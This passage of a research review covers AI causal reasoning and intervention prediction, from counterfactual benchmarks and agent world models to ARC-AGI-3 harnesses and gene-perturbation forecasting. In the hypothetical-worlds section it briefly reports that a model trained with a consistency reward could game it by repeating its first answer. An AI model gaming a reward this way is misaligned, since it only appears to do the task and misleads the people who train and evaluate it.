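METER therefore partly measures whether a model keeps to the passage it has read. Even a medically accurate answer that the heart procedure would halve mortality counts as unfounded if the passage gives no such figure. A planning agent would benefit from combining the passage with what it already knows, but it would also have to detect when the passage overrides that knowledge. The models' errors suggest that they don't do this reliably.

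### Hypothetical worlds

Many useful hypothetical questions have no single right answer, which makes them harder to score. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.5 scored highest with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 56.3. The other three, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3-Max and GLM-5.1, scored between 52 and 55.

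Each score is the average of two ratings by GPT-5.4, not a percentage of correct predictions. For the first rating, GPT-5.4 broke the answer down into causal steps and judged whether the text clearly supported each one. For the second, it rated the answer against a list of things a good answer should cover. An explicit, thorough answer can therefore score well even if it is wrong about what would have happened. GPT-5.4 also comes from the same company as the winner, GPT-5.5, and may have favoured its style.

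Lin and colleagues check whether a model can undo a change, so they don't need to know the correct answer. Suppose a model works out that a woman who has 6 apples and buys 4 has 10. It then changes the question so that she buys 7, and answers 13. It then reverses the change and answers again. If it gets 10 again, the model has *double counterfactual consistency*.

Lin and colleagues tried this on six small open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families, the largest being Phi-4. Sampling answers until the first and last agreed generally improved accuracy on maths problems with an added hypothetical condition. On altered programming problems, it helped the Llama models but hurt the others. It made little difference on the standard maths problems, which they attribute to memorisation.

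Consistency is a weak test because a model can pass it by repeating its first answer, whatever it said in between. Lin and colleagues saw this risk when they used consistency as a reward, and had to stop training early to prevent it. Also, changing a number in a word problem tests whether a model can follow a new premise, and arithmetic determines the effect of the change.

### Training on simulated systems

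Practice might help if models are bad at tracing the effects of a change. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) used GPT-5 to write structural causal models as short computer programs. GPT-5 added one variable at a time, because larger programs were more likely to contain errors when it wrote them all at once. The variables had meaningless four-letter names, so models could not rely on recalled facts about them.

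A small system of this kind might set *dral* to a hidden number, *fimo* to twice *dral*, and *keps* to *fimo* plus another hidden number. Suppose *dral* is 1 and *keps* is 5. What would the values have been if someone had set *fimo* to 0? Since *dral* is 1, *fimo* is 2, so the second hidden number must be 3. With *fimo* at 0, *keps* would have been 3 and *dral* would still have been 1.

Running the program gives the correct answer to any such question. Astorga and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, attempt many of these questions, then trained it on its own correct solutions. Training started with systems of two variables and moved on to four, six and eight. The tests used new systems with up to ten variables, and an answer counted as correct only if every requested value was right.

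| | Meaningless names | Medical names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, no such training | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5, no such training | 44.7% | 60.9% |

The gains carried over only partly to unfamiliar systems. Accuracy rose by about 24 points on new systems like those in training and 13 points on medical systems, which were not in the training data. It also rose on medical systems described in ordinary language instead of code, and on problems adapted from school maths and from published probability models. The results on these adapted problems matter most because GPT-5 did not write the problems, so they are less likely to share patterns with the simulators it wrote. However, a next-generation model without this training beat the trained model on medical systems.

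GPT-5.5's 44.7% is far below its 94.7% on CLadder. The stricter scoring may account for much of the gap. A model that got each of ten variables right 92% of the time, independently, would get all ten right only 43% of the time. GPT-5.5 also did better with medical names than with meaningless ones. It may have relied on medical knowledge even though the program contained everything it needed, or the medical systems may have been simpler.

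Clarke and colleagues' experiments are a reason for caution about such gains. They trained four open models on CLadder questions, and all four scored above 94% after 16,000 examples. After 4,000 examples, the models scored between 59% and 72% on CounterBench, a benchmark new to them, up from about 50% before training. A random forest transferred even better, so the models' improvement may not reflect causal reasoning. CauSim's questions are harder to answer without causal reasoning, since a model has to give exact values for all the variables.

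### From a correct answer to a good action

CLadder and CauSim questions give the model all the information it needs to answer them. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that tests like CLadder measure how accurately a model makes an inference when the question already contains the graph and the data. If questions with invented variables had no shortcuts, a high score on them would show that a model can work out the effect of an action from an accurate description. That ability would be useful to an agent with a good manual for the machine it operates.

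An agent rarely gets such a complete description. If the hospital's records have no column for severity, the calculation cannot begin until someone realises that doctors treat the sickest patients first. A model trained on text about hospitals may identify severity as a missing variable. Recall, which the parrots objection treats as a substitute for causal reasoning, can therefore supply the assumption that the records lack. It could also supply a wrong one, for example if this hospital reserved the drug for mild cases.

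Choosing between actions also requires knowing how large their effects are. Suppose the drug raises recovery by 10 points and an operation raises it by 12, but the operation kills one patient in twenty. A model could correctly answer "yes" when asked whether each treatment helps and still recommend the wrong one, an error that CLadder's yes-or-no format cannot detect.

These tests also don't compare a model's answers with what happens after a real action. Zhao and colleagues note that "intervention" in tests like METER means adding an action to a story, not manipulating the process that produces the data. If a manual omits that a machine overheats, a model can reason correctly from the manual and still break the machine. To avoid that, the model would have to test the machine cautiously and revise its predictions, like any agent that gathers its own evidence.

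## Language-model agents in unfamiliar environments

Researchers can test a language model that can act by comparing its predictions with what happens next, instead of writing questions for it. A common setting is ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. The agent enters a command, and the game describes the result.

### Known rules and unknown contents

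Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, trained a small language model to predict the game's response to a command. The training data covered 48,000 commands and their results. The agent had considered but not chosen 44% of these commands, and the researchers tried them out so the data were not limited to the agent's choices.

They then tested whether the predictions helped the agent choose:

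1. The agent proposes four commands.
2. The world model predicts the game's reply to each one.
3. A *critic*, a network that estimates the agent's chance of eventually completing the task, rates each predicted situation.
4. The agent carries out the command with the highest rating.

| How the agent chose among its four commands | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The command it proposed most often | 56.9% |
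| Predictions from a language model with no training on the game | 61.7% |
| Predictions from the trained world model | 66.4% |
| True replies, from a copy of the game | 70.4% |

Without any training on the game, the language model produced about half the gain that the trained world model did, presumably because its earlier training had covered a good deal about kitchens.

On new data, the trained model exactly predicted 99.7% of the replies that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of those that revealed objects the agent had not seen. For example, the rules of the game determine what happens when the agent puts an apple it is holding into an open fridge, but the result of opening a closed drawer also depends on what is inside, which the agent has no way of knowing. The model had therefore learned the rules almost perfectly, and nearly all its mistakes came from missing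 information about the current state.

The model's guesses about hidden objects still seem to have been useful. When Gao and colleagues gave the critic true replies but deleted the newly revealed objects, the agent completed 59.1% of tasks, fewer than with the model's guesses. The deletions may also have hurt the critic's performance, because it was trained on complete replies.

Even with true replies, the agent failed three tasks in ten. It looked only one step ahead, and the critic was often wrong about which situation was better. Among 195 pairs of commands with different estimated chances of success, the critic ranked 57% correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

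These tests used new games with the same rules, so the 99.7% result shows that a language model can learn the effects of actions from examples and apply what it learned in new situations. It does not show that the model can predict what happens when the rules change.

### When better predictions do not improve choices

If prediction helps an agent choose, training it to predict might make it a better agent. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training copies of one language model in different ways on the game ALFWorld. One copy was rewarded for predicting what the game would show next. For another, the researchers replaced the correct answers with observations from other moments in the game. A third was rewarded by coin toss.

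| Training | Predictions judged correct | Success in one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 11% | 56% |
| Correct observations | 57% | 37% | 84% |
| Wrong observations | 27% | 35% | 83% |
| Coin tosses | 53% | 30% | 87% |

Training on wrong observations made the model's predictions much worse but still tripled its success rate. Training on correct observations instead raised the success rate by less than three percentage points more. When the prompt did not list the permitted commands, the copy trained on correct observations had the lowest success rate of the three, at 9% compared with 14% to 15% for the others.

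Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than better prediction. Before training, 63% of the agent's steps failed to produce a valid action, and it spent a quarter of its steps repeating itself. All three kinds of training cut failed steps to 20% or less and repetition to about 3% or less. The trained models also compared alternatives more often before acting.

Gao and colleagues ran a similar control but found that the content of the predictions did matter. They trained their agent to prefer the commands that the world model and critic had rated highest, without any reward for completing tasks. Its success rate when acting alone rose from 57.1% to 65.3%. Training it to prefer its own most common proposals instead left the rate at 56.9%.

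Two differences could explain this. Gao and colleagues' agent already completed over half its tasks, so it had less to gain from learning to enter valid commands. Their training also used the predictions to decide which actions to encourage, whereas Che and colleagues rewarded the predictions themselves and measured whether the agent's actions improved. Gao and colleagues' full method, which applies the comparisons throughout reinforcement learning, raised the success rate on ALFWorld from 63.5% with the standard algorithm to 87.5%, and from 39.3% to 52.9% on ScienceWorld, a harder text game about scientific tasks.

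An agent can also have accurate predictions available and not use them. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026), agents could try actions in a simulator before committing to them. In the games and robot tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right. Most models still did worse on average with the simulator than without it; the exception was the GPT-5 family.

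Some models consulted the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, and within the GPT family the larger models used it less than the smaller ones. When agents ran simulations, they misused about 15% of the results. They sometimes simulated the wrong action, misread the result, or understood it correctly but did not act on it. Gao and colleagues avoided these problems by having a program simulate every proposed command and pick the one with the highest rating, so the agent never had to decide when to run a simulation. Newer models may also use such tools better than the ones Qian and colleagues tested.

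### Software, memory and negotiation

World models have also helped agents outside household games, though often only slightly. *Computer-Using World Model* (Guan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents one for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, where a wrong click can damage a document in ways the agent cannot always undo. One network describes in words what an action will change on the screen, and a second edits the current screenshot to match. An agent asked to protect a workbook with a password can preview the results of several possible clicks and pick the one that opens the right menu.

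The predicted screenshots improved all four agents' results by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points, with the largest gain from 39.0% to 41.9%. When the agents also received the written description, all four did worse than with the screenshot alone, and two did worse than with no world model. Guan and colleagues suggest that the two predictions sometimes contradicted each other.

An agent may learn such a model more easily in software than in a house. Opening a menu, like opening a drawer, reveals items the agent has not seen, but the menu is the same on every computer with that version of the program.

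A world model can also improve while the agent works. The system in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a language model's weights fixed and gives it two kinds of memory. One stores what happened after each earlier action, and the system looks up the five most similar actions before making a prediction. The other stores general rules that a language model writes after a wrong prediction. The system passes a prediction to the agent only if the world model gives it high confidence.

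With one open model, Gemma-4-26B, this raised the share of exact predictions on ALFWorld from 4% to 53%. Some of that gain probably came from learning how the game phrases its replies, since a measure of similarity in meaning rose only from 0.68 to 0.80. The agent's success at tasks improved much less. With one type of agent, the number of tasks solved in five attempts rose from 32 to 35 out of 134 on ALFWorld, and from 40 to 47 out of 90 on ScienceWorld. With the stronger GPT-5.4-mini, results improved in two comparisons and got worse in two.

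Zhang and colleagues also erased the agents' memories between runs. On ScienceWorld, the share of exact predictions fell from 52% to 21%, but the agents' success changed by only about one percentage point. A wrong prediction hurts performance only if it changes the agent's choice, and an agent that sees the real result can often recover. In this test the agents also kept their memories across five attempts at the same task, so they had time to relearn what they needed.

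When an action's result depends on another person, predicting only their most likely response can mislead. *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a seller choosing between two prices. A buyer would accept $90 with probability 0.6 and $80 with probability 0.9. Acceptance is the most likely response to both, so a seller who relied only on that prediction would ask $90. But the expected revenue is $54 from asking $90 and $72 from asking $80.

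Pham and colleagues' model predicts several possible responses to an agent's action, with a probability for each. To create its training data, they saved a conversation at one point, had an agent take the same action 50 times from there, and recorded how the other parties responded. Nobody could repeat a conversation this way with real people, but the other parties were language models. The system had the best average on 13 of 15 measures, including seven of eight in two environments that were absent from its training. In one negotiation game, customers using it got 52% more value from their purchases than agents acting alone. These results show that the system can predict how language models respond, but people may respond differently.

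### Choosing experiments

The agents above mostly had to predict the effects of actions they were already considering. To find an unknown cause, an agent also has to decide what to try. Lampinen and colleagues showed that a small network can learn to do this by imitation. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general-purpose language models can do it in systems where their background knowledge is unreliable.

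In the main test, the output of a production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has dropped. The agent can adjust about 25 controls and measure 26 signals. The controls and signals have realistic names, but the test's program assigns each control's causal role at random. The agent can run up to 15 experiments. In each one, it either measures 400 units as they currently run, or sets some controls and measures 400 new units. It then recommends a fix. The fix counts as working if it achieves at least 90% of the best improvement the researchers' search found.

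There are nine kinds of hidden problem. The table gives the share of systems that each model fixed.

| What makes the problem hard | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signal shares a cause with the output but does not affect it | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| The records leave out some units in a misleading way | 56% | 50% | 58% |
| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 56% | 39% | 38% |
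| Only one control can reach the hidden cause | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| One control changes the reported output but not the real one | 78% | 72% | 72% |
| Too little and too much of a treatment both fail | 72% | 61% | 37% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| A treatment helps some units and harms others, and there is a second cause | 6% | 0% | 0% |

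The figures for the two GPT models come from 18 attempts at each kind of problem, so 6% means one success. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 come from 60 attempts at each kind.

For the systems in the third row, the records are misleading in the same way as the hospital records, in which the drug appeared harmful. GPT-6 Astra found a working fix in more than half of these systems, which it could not have done by relying on the correlation in the records.

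Chen and colleagues also required the agent to explain the problem by identifying the signal that marks the hidden cause, the misleading signals and the direction of each effect. GPT-6 Astra produced both a working fix and an adequate explanation in 43% of systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open models did so in fewer than 4%. An agent can therefore find an action that works without understanding why, although knowing why would help if the system later changed.

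The records of each investigation show that the agents could recognise a good result but had trouble finding an experiment that would produce one. Across all models, agents that tried a working fix recommended it 95% of the time. In its first run, GPT-6 Astra tested a control that acted on the cause in 94% of systems, but tried a working fix in only 50%. Its unsuccessful attempts usually lacked the right dose or a second control. Claude Opus 5.5 more often failed earlier, testing such a control on its own in only 59% of systems.

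A simple program fixed 51% of systems, almost as many as the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, which fixed 53%. The program ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them in that order, so a misleading correlation wasted experiments but did not necessarily lead to a wrong fix. A causal discovery algorithm followed by the same tests fixed 46%, and trying random controls and doses fixed 13%. The correlation-based program could not solve the last two kinds of problem in the table either.

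The agents did much better when they were told what to investigate. In a second test, Chen and colleagues asked specific questions about causes, and nine of 17 models answered at least 96% of the simplest ones correctly with at least one version of the agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best models on the harder questions, with scores of up to 90%, yet it almost never repaired a system. The questions in this test, like those in most question-answering benchmarks, name the cause and effect to compare, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can investigate a problem by itself.

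Chen and colleagues cite other recent tests in which language models act as experimenters. In BoxingGym (2025), agents design experiments to discover a hidden probabilistic model, and in PhysGym (2025) and NewtonBench (2026), they probe simulated worlds for physical laws. In a 2025 study by Rushil Gupta, Jason Hartford and Bang Liu, agents chose genes to perturb and molecules to design. When the researchers shuffled the experimental results, the agents' performance barely changed, which suggests that the agents relied on what they already knew and learned little from the experiments. The agents also did worse than standard statistical methods.

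### Games without instructions

The agents in Chen and colleagues' test were at least given a goal and a list of controls. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduces turn-based games without instructions, so a player must find out both what the actions do and how to win. The games avoid language and require only basic concepts, such as objects. In the designers' tests, people could solve all of the games.

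Everything an agent learns about a game's rules comes from its own actions, so the data are interventional from the start. The test measures how quickly the agent can use them. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for a completed level depends on how many actions the agent took compared with the second-best of ten first-time human players:

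$$\text{score} = \min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{agent's actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that takes five times as many scores 4%. ARC Prize planned to stop agents when they reached five times the human's action count. Later levels have more weight in the score. Only actions that change the game are counted, so thinking does not lower the score.

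At the launch in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The best score was 0.37% according to The Decoder and 0.50% according to a later revision of ARC Prize's paper. If every completed level earns at least 4%, a score of 0.50% means the model completed at most an eighth of the levels by weight. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

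That score could mean Astra completed every level with about 26% more actions than the human players, or that it matched them on some levels and failed on others. In either case, it had to learn the effects of unfamiliar actions within a few attempts, without being given a causal graph.

### What the agent remembers between actions

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's *Standard harness*. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and actions back to the game. The Standard harness lets the model write notes and keep them during a game. Astra scored 99.9% with the *Provider Adapter harness*, which, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, preserves the model's reasoning between actions and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

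Neither harness gives the model the rules of a game, so the model has to learn them during play. The harnesses differ in how much of its earlier experience the model can still use. This matters because an agent that forgets why it ruled out a hypothesis may have to test it again, and the extra actions lower its score.

The results in TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* suggest that memory mattered more than long reasoning. With reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points more than it scored on the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. In cases it solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

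An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed a similar effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running it with the same two features, retained reasoning and condensed history. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%. In the official harness, the model lost its reasoning after every action.

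An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the same explanation in a different setting. The agents normally saw only the latest result and their own notes from the previous turn, although they could run code on the stored data. When GPT-6 Astra could see the whole conversation, it both repaired and explained 56% of the systems, up from 41%. GPT-6.1 Sol did not improve, so memory does not limit every model.

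Whether the Provider Adapter score is a fair measure of Astra depends on what one wants to know. The Standard harness gives a better comparison between models from different companies, while the Provider Adapter comes closer to showing what Astra can do when it keeps its context. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tests how such surrounding software affects agents. It treats a game with a changed description, or without its images, as a different environment even if the underlying task is the same.

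A harness can also contain human knowledge of the games, which would defeat the purpose of the test. With a hand-designed harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rejects such harnesses but accepts general settings that are available to all of a provider's customers and were not developed for the benchmark.

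### How unfamiliar the games are

Nobody gave the models the rules of the test games, but newer models may have been trained on similar ones. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved over its predecessor much less on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, says this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, although the results cannot show what data Anthropic used.

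A model that states a game's rules before its first move cannot have learned them by experimenting in that game. It has recognised the kind of game, much as a person who has played many platform games expects a character who walks off a ledge to fall. Correct expectations speed up learning, but an agent still needs to notice when its expectations are wrong.

Scores alone also don't show how people manage this. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) notes that ARC Prize's recordings of human players show their actions but not their reasoning. The study therefore had people think aloud while they worked out the rules and goals, so that researchers can compare these explanations with the models' records.

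ARC-AGI-3 also leaves out some of the difficulties of finding causes. A player sees how the screen changes after each action and can try again. In Chen and colleagues' systems, the agent never sees the output it is supposed to restore, and a single change may help little if the loss has two causes. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on the ARC-AGI-3 games when it used the Provider Adapter, but it fixed only one of 18 systems in which the loss had two independent causes.

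## Predicting the results of real experiments

A program generated the systems that Chen and colleagues' agents repaired, so the researchers could score the agents exactly. Real experiments are a harder test because nobody knows the result until someone runs the experiment. Cell biology supplies the most data of this kind, from gene-suppression experiments like those used to test causal discovery methods. Here the task is to predict how suppressing a gene changes the activity of other genes, and the AI system doesn't have to draw a causal graph.

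### Forecasting what a gene does

*Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* presented a neural network that predicts the effect of suppressing a gene not suppressed in its training data. GEARS relates the new gene to those that were suppressed through Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do. In its developers' tests, it beat an older network called CPA, a prediction of no change, and a method that spreads effects through an inferred gene network. Later "foundation models", such as scGPT and scFoundation, were first trained on measurements from millions of cells, from which they were supposed to learn how genes relate to each other.

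Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models, GEARS and CPA with much simpler methods. Their first test used 100 genes and 124 pairs of genes that researchers had activated in K562 cells, a cancer cell line. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then forecast the other 62 pairs. The error was the distance between the predicted activity $\hat y_g$ and the measured activity $y_g$ over the 1,000 most active genes:

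$$L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_g (\hat y_g - y_g)^2}$$

The main baseline added the effects of activating each gene alone. If a gene's activity is 5 in undisturbed cells (on a logarithmic scale), 6 after activating gene A and 7 after activating gene B, the baseline predicts 6 + 7 − 5 = 8 after activating both. It used no data on genes activated together, yet every deep model had a substantially higher error.

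Adding the separate effects of two genes cannot predict interactions, where the combined effect differs from the sum. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene. None of the deep models detected them better than a baseline that always predicts no change, which amounts to guessing an interaction wherever the separate effects add up to a large change.

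The second test concerned single genes absent from the training data, in K562 cells and a second cell line, RPE1. One baseline predicted the average result of all the training perturbations, whichever gene was suppressed. Another was a linear model,

$$Y \approx G W P^{T} + b$$

where $b$ is that average, each row of $G$ describes a measured gene in ten numbers, each row of $P$ describes a suppressed gene in the same way, and $W$ links the two. For a new gene, the model takes the row of $P$ from $G$. It therefore predicts what a gene does to others from how its own activity responded when researchers suppressed other genes. No deep model consistently beat either baseline.

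The same linear model consistently beat all the other methods when $P$ was learned from suppression experiments in a different cell line. Pretraining on large collections of ordinary cell measurements helped only slightly more than random numbers. This fits the theory about passive data but is not a clean test of it, because the second cell line also supplied results for many of the same genes.

In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) also found that a simple baseline outperformed the best deep models. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues suggest that earlier papers reported success partly because they used easy comparisons, such as CPA, which was not designed to predict the effects of unseen genes. The benchmark Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues ran covered only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines.

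### The dispute over metrics

A prediction can have a low error and still be useless. Suppose that suppressing a gene changes 10 of 1,000 genes by one unit each. A model that identifies all ten changes, but is off by 0.2 on every gene, has a total squared error of 1,000 × 0.04 = 40. Predicting that nothing changes gives an error of only 10. *Diversity by Design* (2025) argues that the many genes that don't respond dilute the real signal, which pushes models towards predicting the average. It proposes giving more weight to genes that respond, both in training and in scoring. If the ten genes count 100 times as much as the others, the model's error is about 80, while predicting no change gives an error of 1,000.

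A different problem with correlation is that it can be high for a prediction that captures only what perturbations have in common. *Pearson delta* is the correlation between predicted and real changes from undisturbed cells. Suppose every perturbation changes the first two of four genes by 3 and −3, perhaps because the procedure stresses the cell, and suppressing one gene also changes the other two by 1 and −1. Predicting only the shared response gives a correlation of 0.95, though the prediction contains nothing specific to the suppressed gene. If we instead measure changes from the average perturbed cell, the same prediction contains no signal. Viñas Torné and colleagues propose this second kind of comparison in *Systema*. They tested CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets and found that simple averages performed about as well.

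*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, by Miller and colleagues, reaches the opposite conclusion and attributes the negative results largely to the metrics. According to slides from an EMBL (2025) workshop, Miller's team wants metrics that clearly separate a positive control from a negative one. For example, a metric should score a repeat of the experiment much better than the average response. If a metric doesn't do this, a tie between a deep model and the average response shows little about the model.

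The objection is sound, but it does not refute the earlier results. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also scored the forecasts for pairs on the genes that changed most, and the additive baseline still did best. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, concludes that "the jury is still out". The problem also does not only favour simple methods over deep ones. *VCBench* (2026) finds that linear methods can agree well with the overall measurements while making substantial errors about which genes respond.

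Poor data may limit every method. The company Cellular Intelligence reports that in its study of more than 2,000 combinations of models, tasks and noise levels, performance depended predictably on measurement noise. Many current techniques detect fewer than half of the RNA molecules in a cell.

### The Virtual Cell Challenge

Arc Institute, a biology research organisation in California, has tried to settle such arguments with a public competition. For the first, in 2025, it suppressed 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells. *PRiMeFlow* (2026) reports that 150 of the genes were for training, 50 for a public test and 100 for the final test. Teams could also use any other data they had.

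More than 1,200 teams submitted results. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, almost all the models had a higher average error than the simple baseline. This hardly affected the ranking, because doing worse than the baseline carried no penalty. Teams therefore concentrated on the other two measures, which were whether a model correctly identified the genes that responded and whether each prediction was closer to the result of its own experiment than to the results of the others.

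Teams could raise the last of these scores by exaggerating the effects they predict. Suppose suppressing gene A raises the activity of two other genes by 2 units each, and suppressing gene B does nothing. If a team predicts that suppressing A will raise each of the two genes by 0.2 units, its forecast differs from A's result by a total of 3.6 units and from B's by only 0.4, so it matches the wrong experiment. Multiplying the forecast by 20 gives 4 units for each gene, which differs from A's result by a total of 4 units and from B's by 8. The forecast now matches the right experiment, although its error has grown from 3.6 units to 4.

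The winning team combined a neural network with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had responded in the training data. The team reported that purely AI-based approaches did not consistently beat statistical baselines on two of the three measures. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) reports that a regression model first published in 1970 led the leaderboard for a while and finished 15th.

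Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) changed the task by asking teams to predict the effects of suppressing genes in six cell lines for which they saw only undisturbed cells. Three of the lines were used for the final ranking. The organisers supplied no training set and replaced the original three scoring measures with six.

Illumina (2026), a maker of DNA-sequencing machines, announced in November that it had won the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) gives its score as 0.4399 and reports that all of the top seven teams drew on real experiments. Illumina used its Billion Cell Atlas, which it says records the effects of changing genes across the whole genome in more than 200 cell lines. The cell lines in the final test were new to the model, but its training data probably included changes to the same genes in other cells. Placing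 first among about 1,500 competitors shows only that the model's predictions were the best available, not that they could replace the experiment.

Other results from 2026 are mixed. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports that a simple calibration did at least as well as deep models at predicting how a new group of cells responds to a known stimulus. *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category* evaluated three foundation models with tests fixed in advance and found only partial replication. It also cites an analysis of the challenge data which found that the main predictable signal for unseen genes was the size of the response.

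The strongest claim for a deep model came in December from Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026). *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* describes a language model trained on 564 million cell profiles and then on the results of 15,905 perturbations. The model predicts how a response differs from the average, so it cannot do well by repeating the average. Across 32 held-out settings, it recovered 49% of the achievable signal, compared with 33% for the average response and 31% for the best published model of similar breadth.

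These are the developers' own figures, but they also tested new interventions in the laboratory. They used CellGemma to screen 15,000 compounds and every gene for ways to make thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein that engineered immune cells can target. Some of the compounds it ranked highly, none of which were in its training or evaluation data, raised the level of the protein and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, though the effects varied between cell lines. A screen can be useful even if many of its predictions are wrong, because the laboratory needs only a few good candidates to test.

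Google's *CellGemma* reports that its model also had help from two inputs, the molecular structure of each drug and a local network of interacting proteins for each gene. These inputs do not specify what suppressing a gene will do, but they help the model compare a new intervention with familiar ones.

### Checking records against randomised trials

In medicine and economics, researchers more often estimate an intervention's effect from records of what people did. A randomised trial of the same intervention can then show whether the estimate was right. The economist Robert LaLonde published the classic comparison in 1986. An American programme in the 1970s had offered subsidised work to people who struggled to find jobs, choosing participants at random from those eligible. LaLonde replaced the randomised control group with people from national surveys and found that the usual statistical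 methods did not reliably reproduce the trial's result.

In the version of the data researchers now use most, the trial shows that the programme raised 1978 earnings by about $1,800. A raw comparison with one of the national surveys suggests that it lowered them by about $15,200, because most people in the survey had never had trouble finding work. In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba restricted the sample to people with two years of recorded earnings before the programme. They compared people with similar chances of joining and got estimates between about $1,500 and $1,800. Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd later found that this success depended heavily on the choice of sample and variables.

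Machine learning has not removed this dependence. In 2024, Guido Imbens and Yiqing Xu reanalysed LaLonde's data with newer estimators, including some based on causal forests, which average many decision trees to estimate effects for different kinds of people. The methods gave largely similar estimates once the groups contained enough comparable people. Imbens and Xu warn that this similarity does not make the estimates causal, because all the methods rely on the records including every important difference between the groups. They recommend extra checks, such as looking for an "effect" on earnings in a year before the programme began. The prior-data fitted networks described earlier rely on similar assumptions and have mostly been tested on simulated outcomes.

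The RCT-DUPLICATE programme made the comparison for drugs. In 2023, Shirley Wang, Sebastian Schneeweiss and colleagues reported on 32 trials they had imitated using American insurance records. For each trial, they selected patients who met its entry rules as closely as the records allowed, then estimated the treatment's effect on the same outcome by comparing new users with similar users of the alternative. The correlation between their estimates and the trials' results was 0.82.

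Most of the disagreement came from trials that the researchers could not imitate well with the records. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials they could copy closely and 0.53 for the other 16. Some of those other 16 started treatment in hospital, where insurance records contain little detail about individual drugs, and others required patients to stop a medicine they were already taking. The researchers divided the trials this way after seeing the results, so the difference may be somewhat exaggerated. Careful experts also chose the comparison, the starting date and the possible confounders for every trial, so the programme does not show what a system could learn from the records alone.

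### Forecasting surveys and policies

Language models can attempt a forecast without any records. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects and over 105,000 participants. In a typical experiment of this kind, researchers show some people a message and compare their opinions with those of people who did not see it. Hewitt and colleagues gave GPT-4 the materials and asked it to answer as various Americans would. The effects in its simulated answers had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

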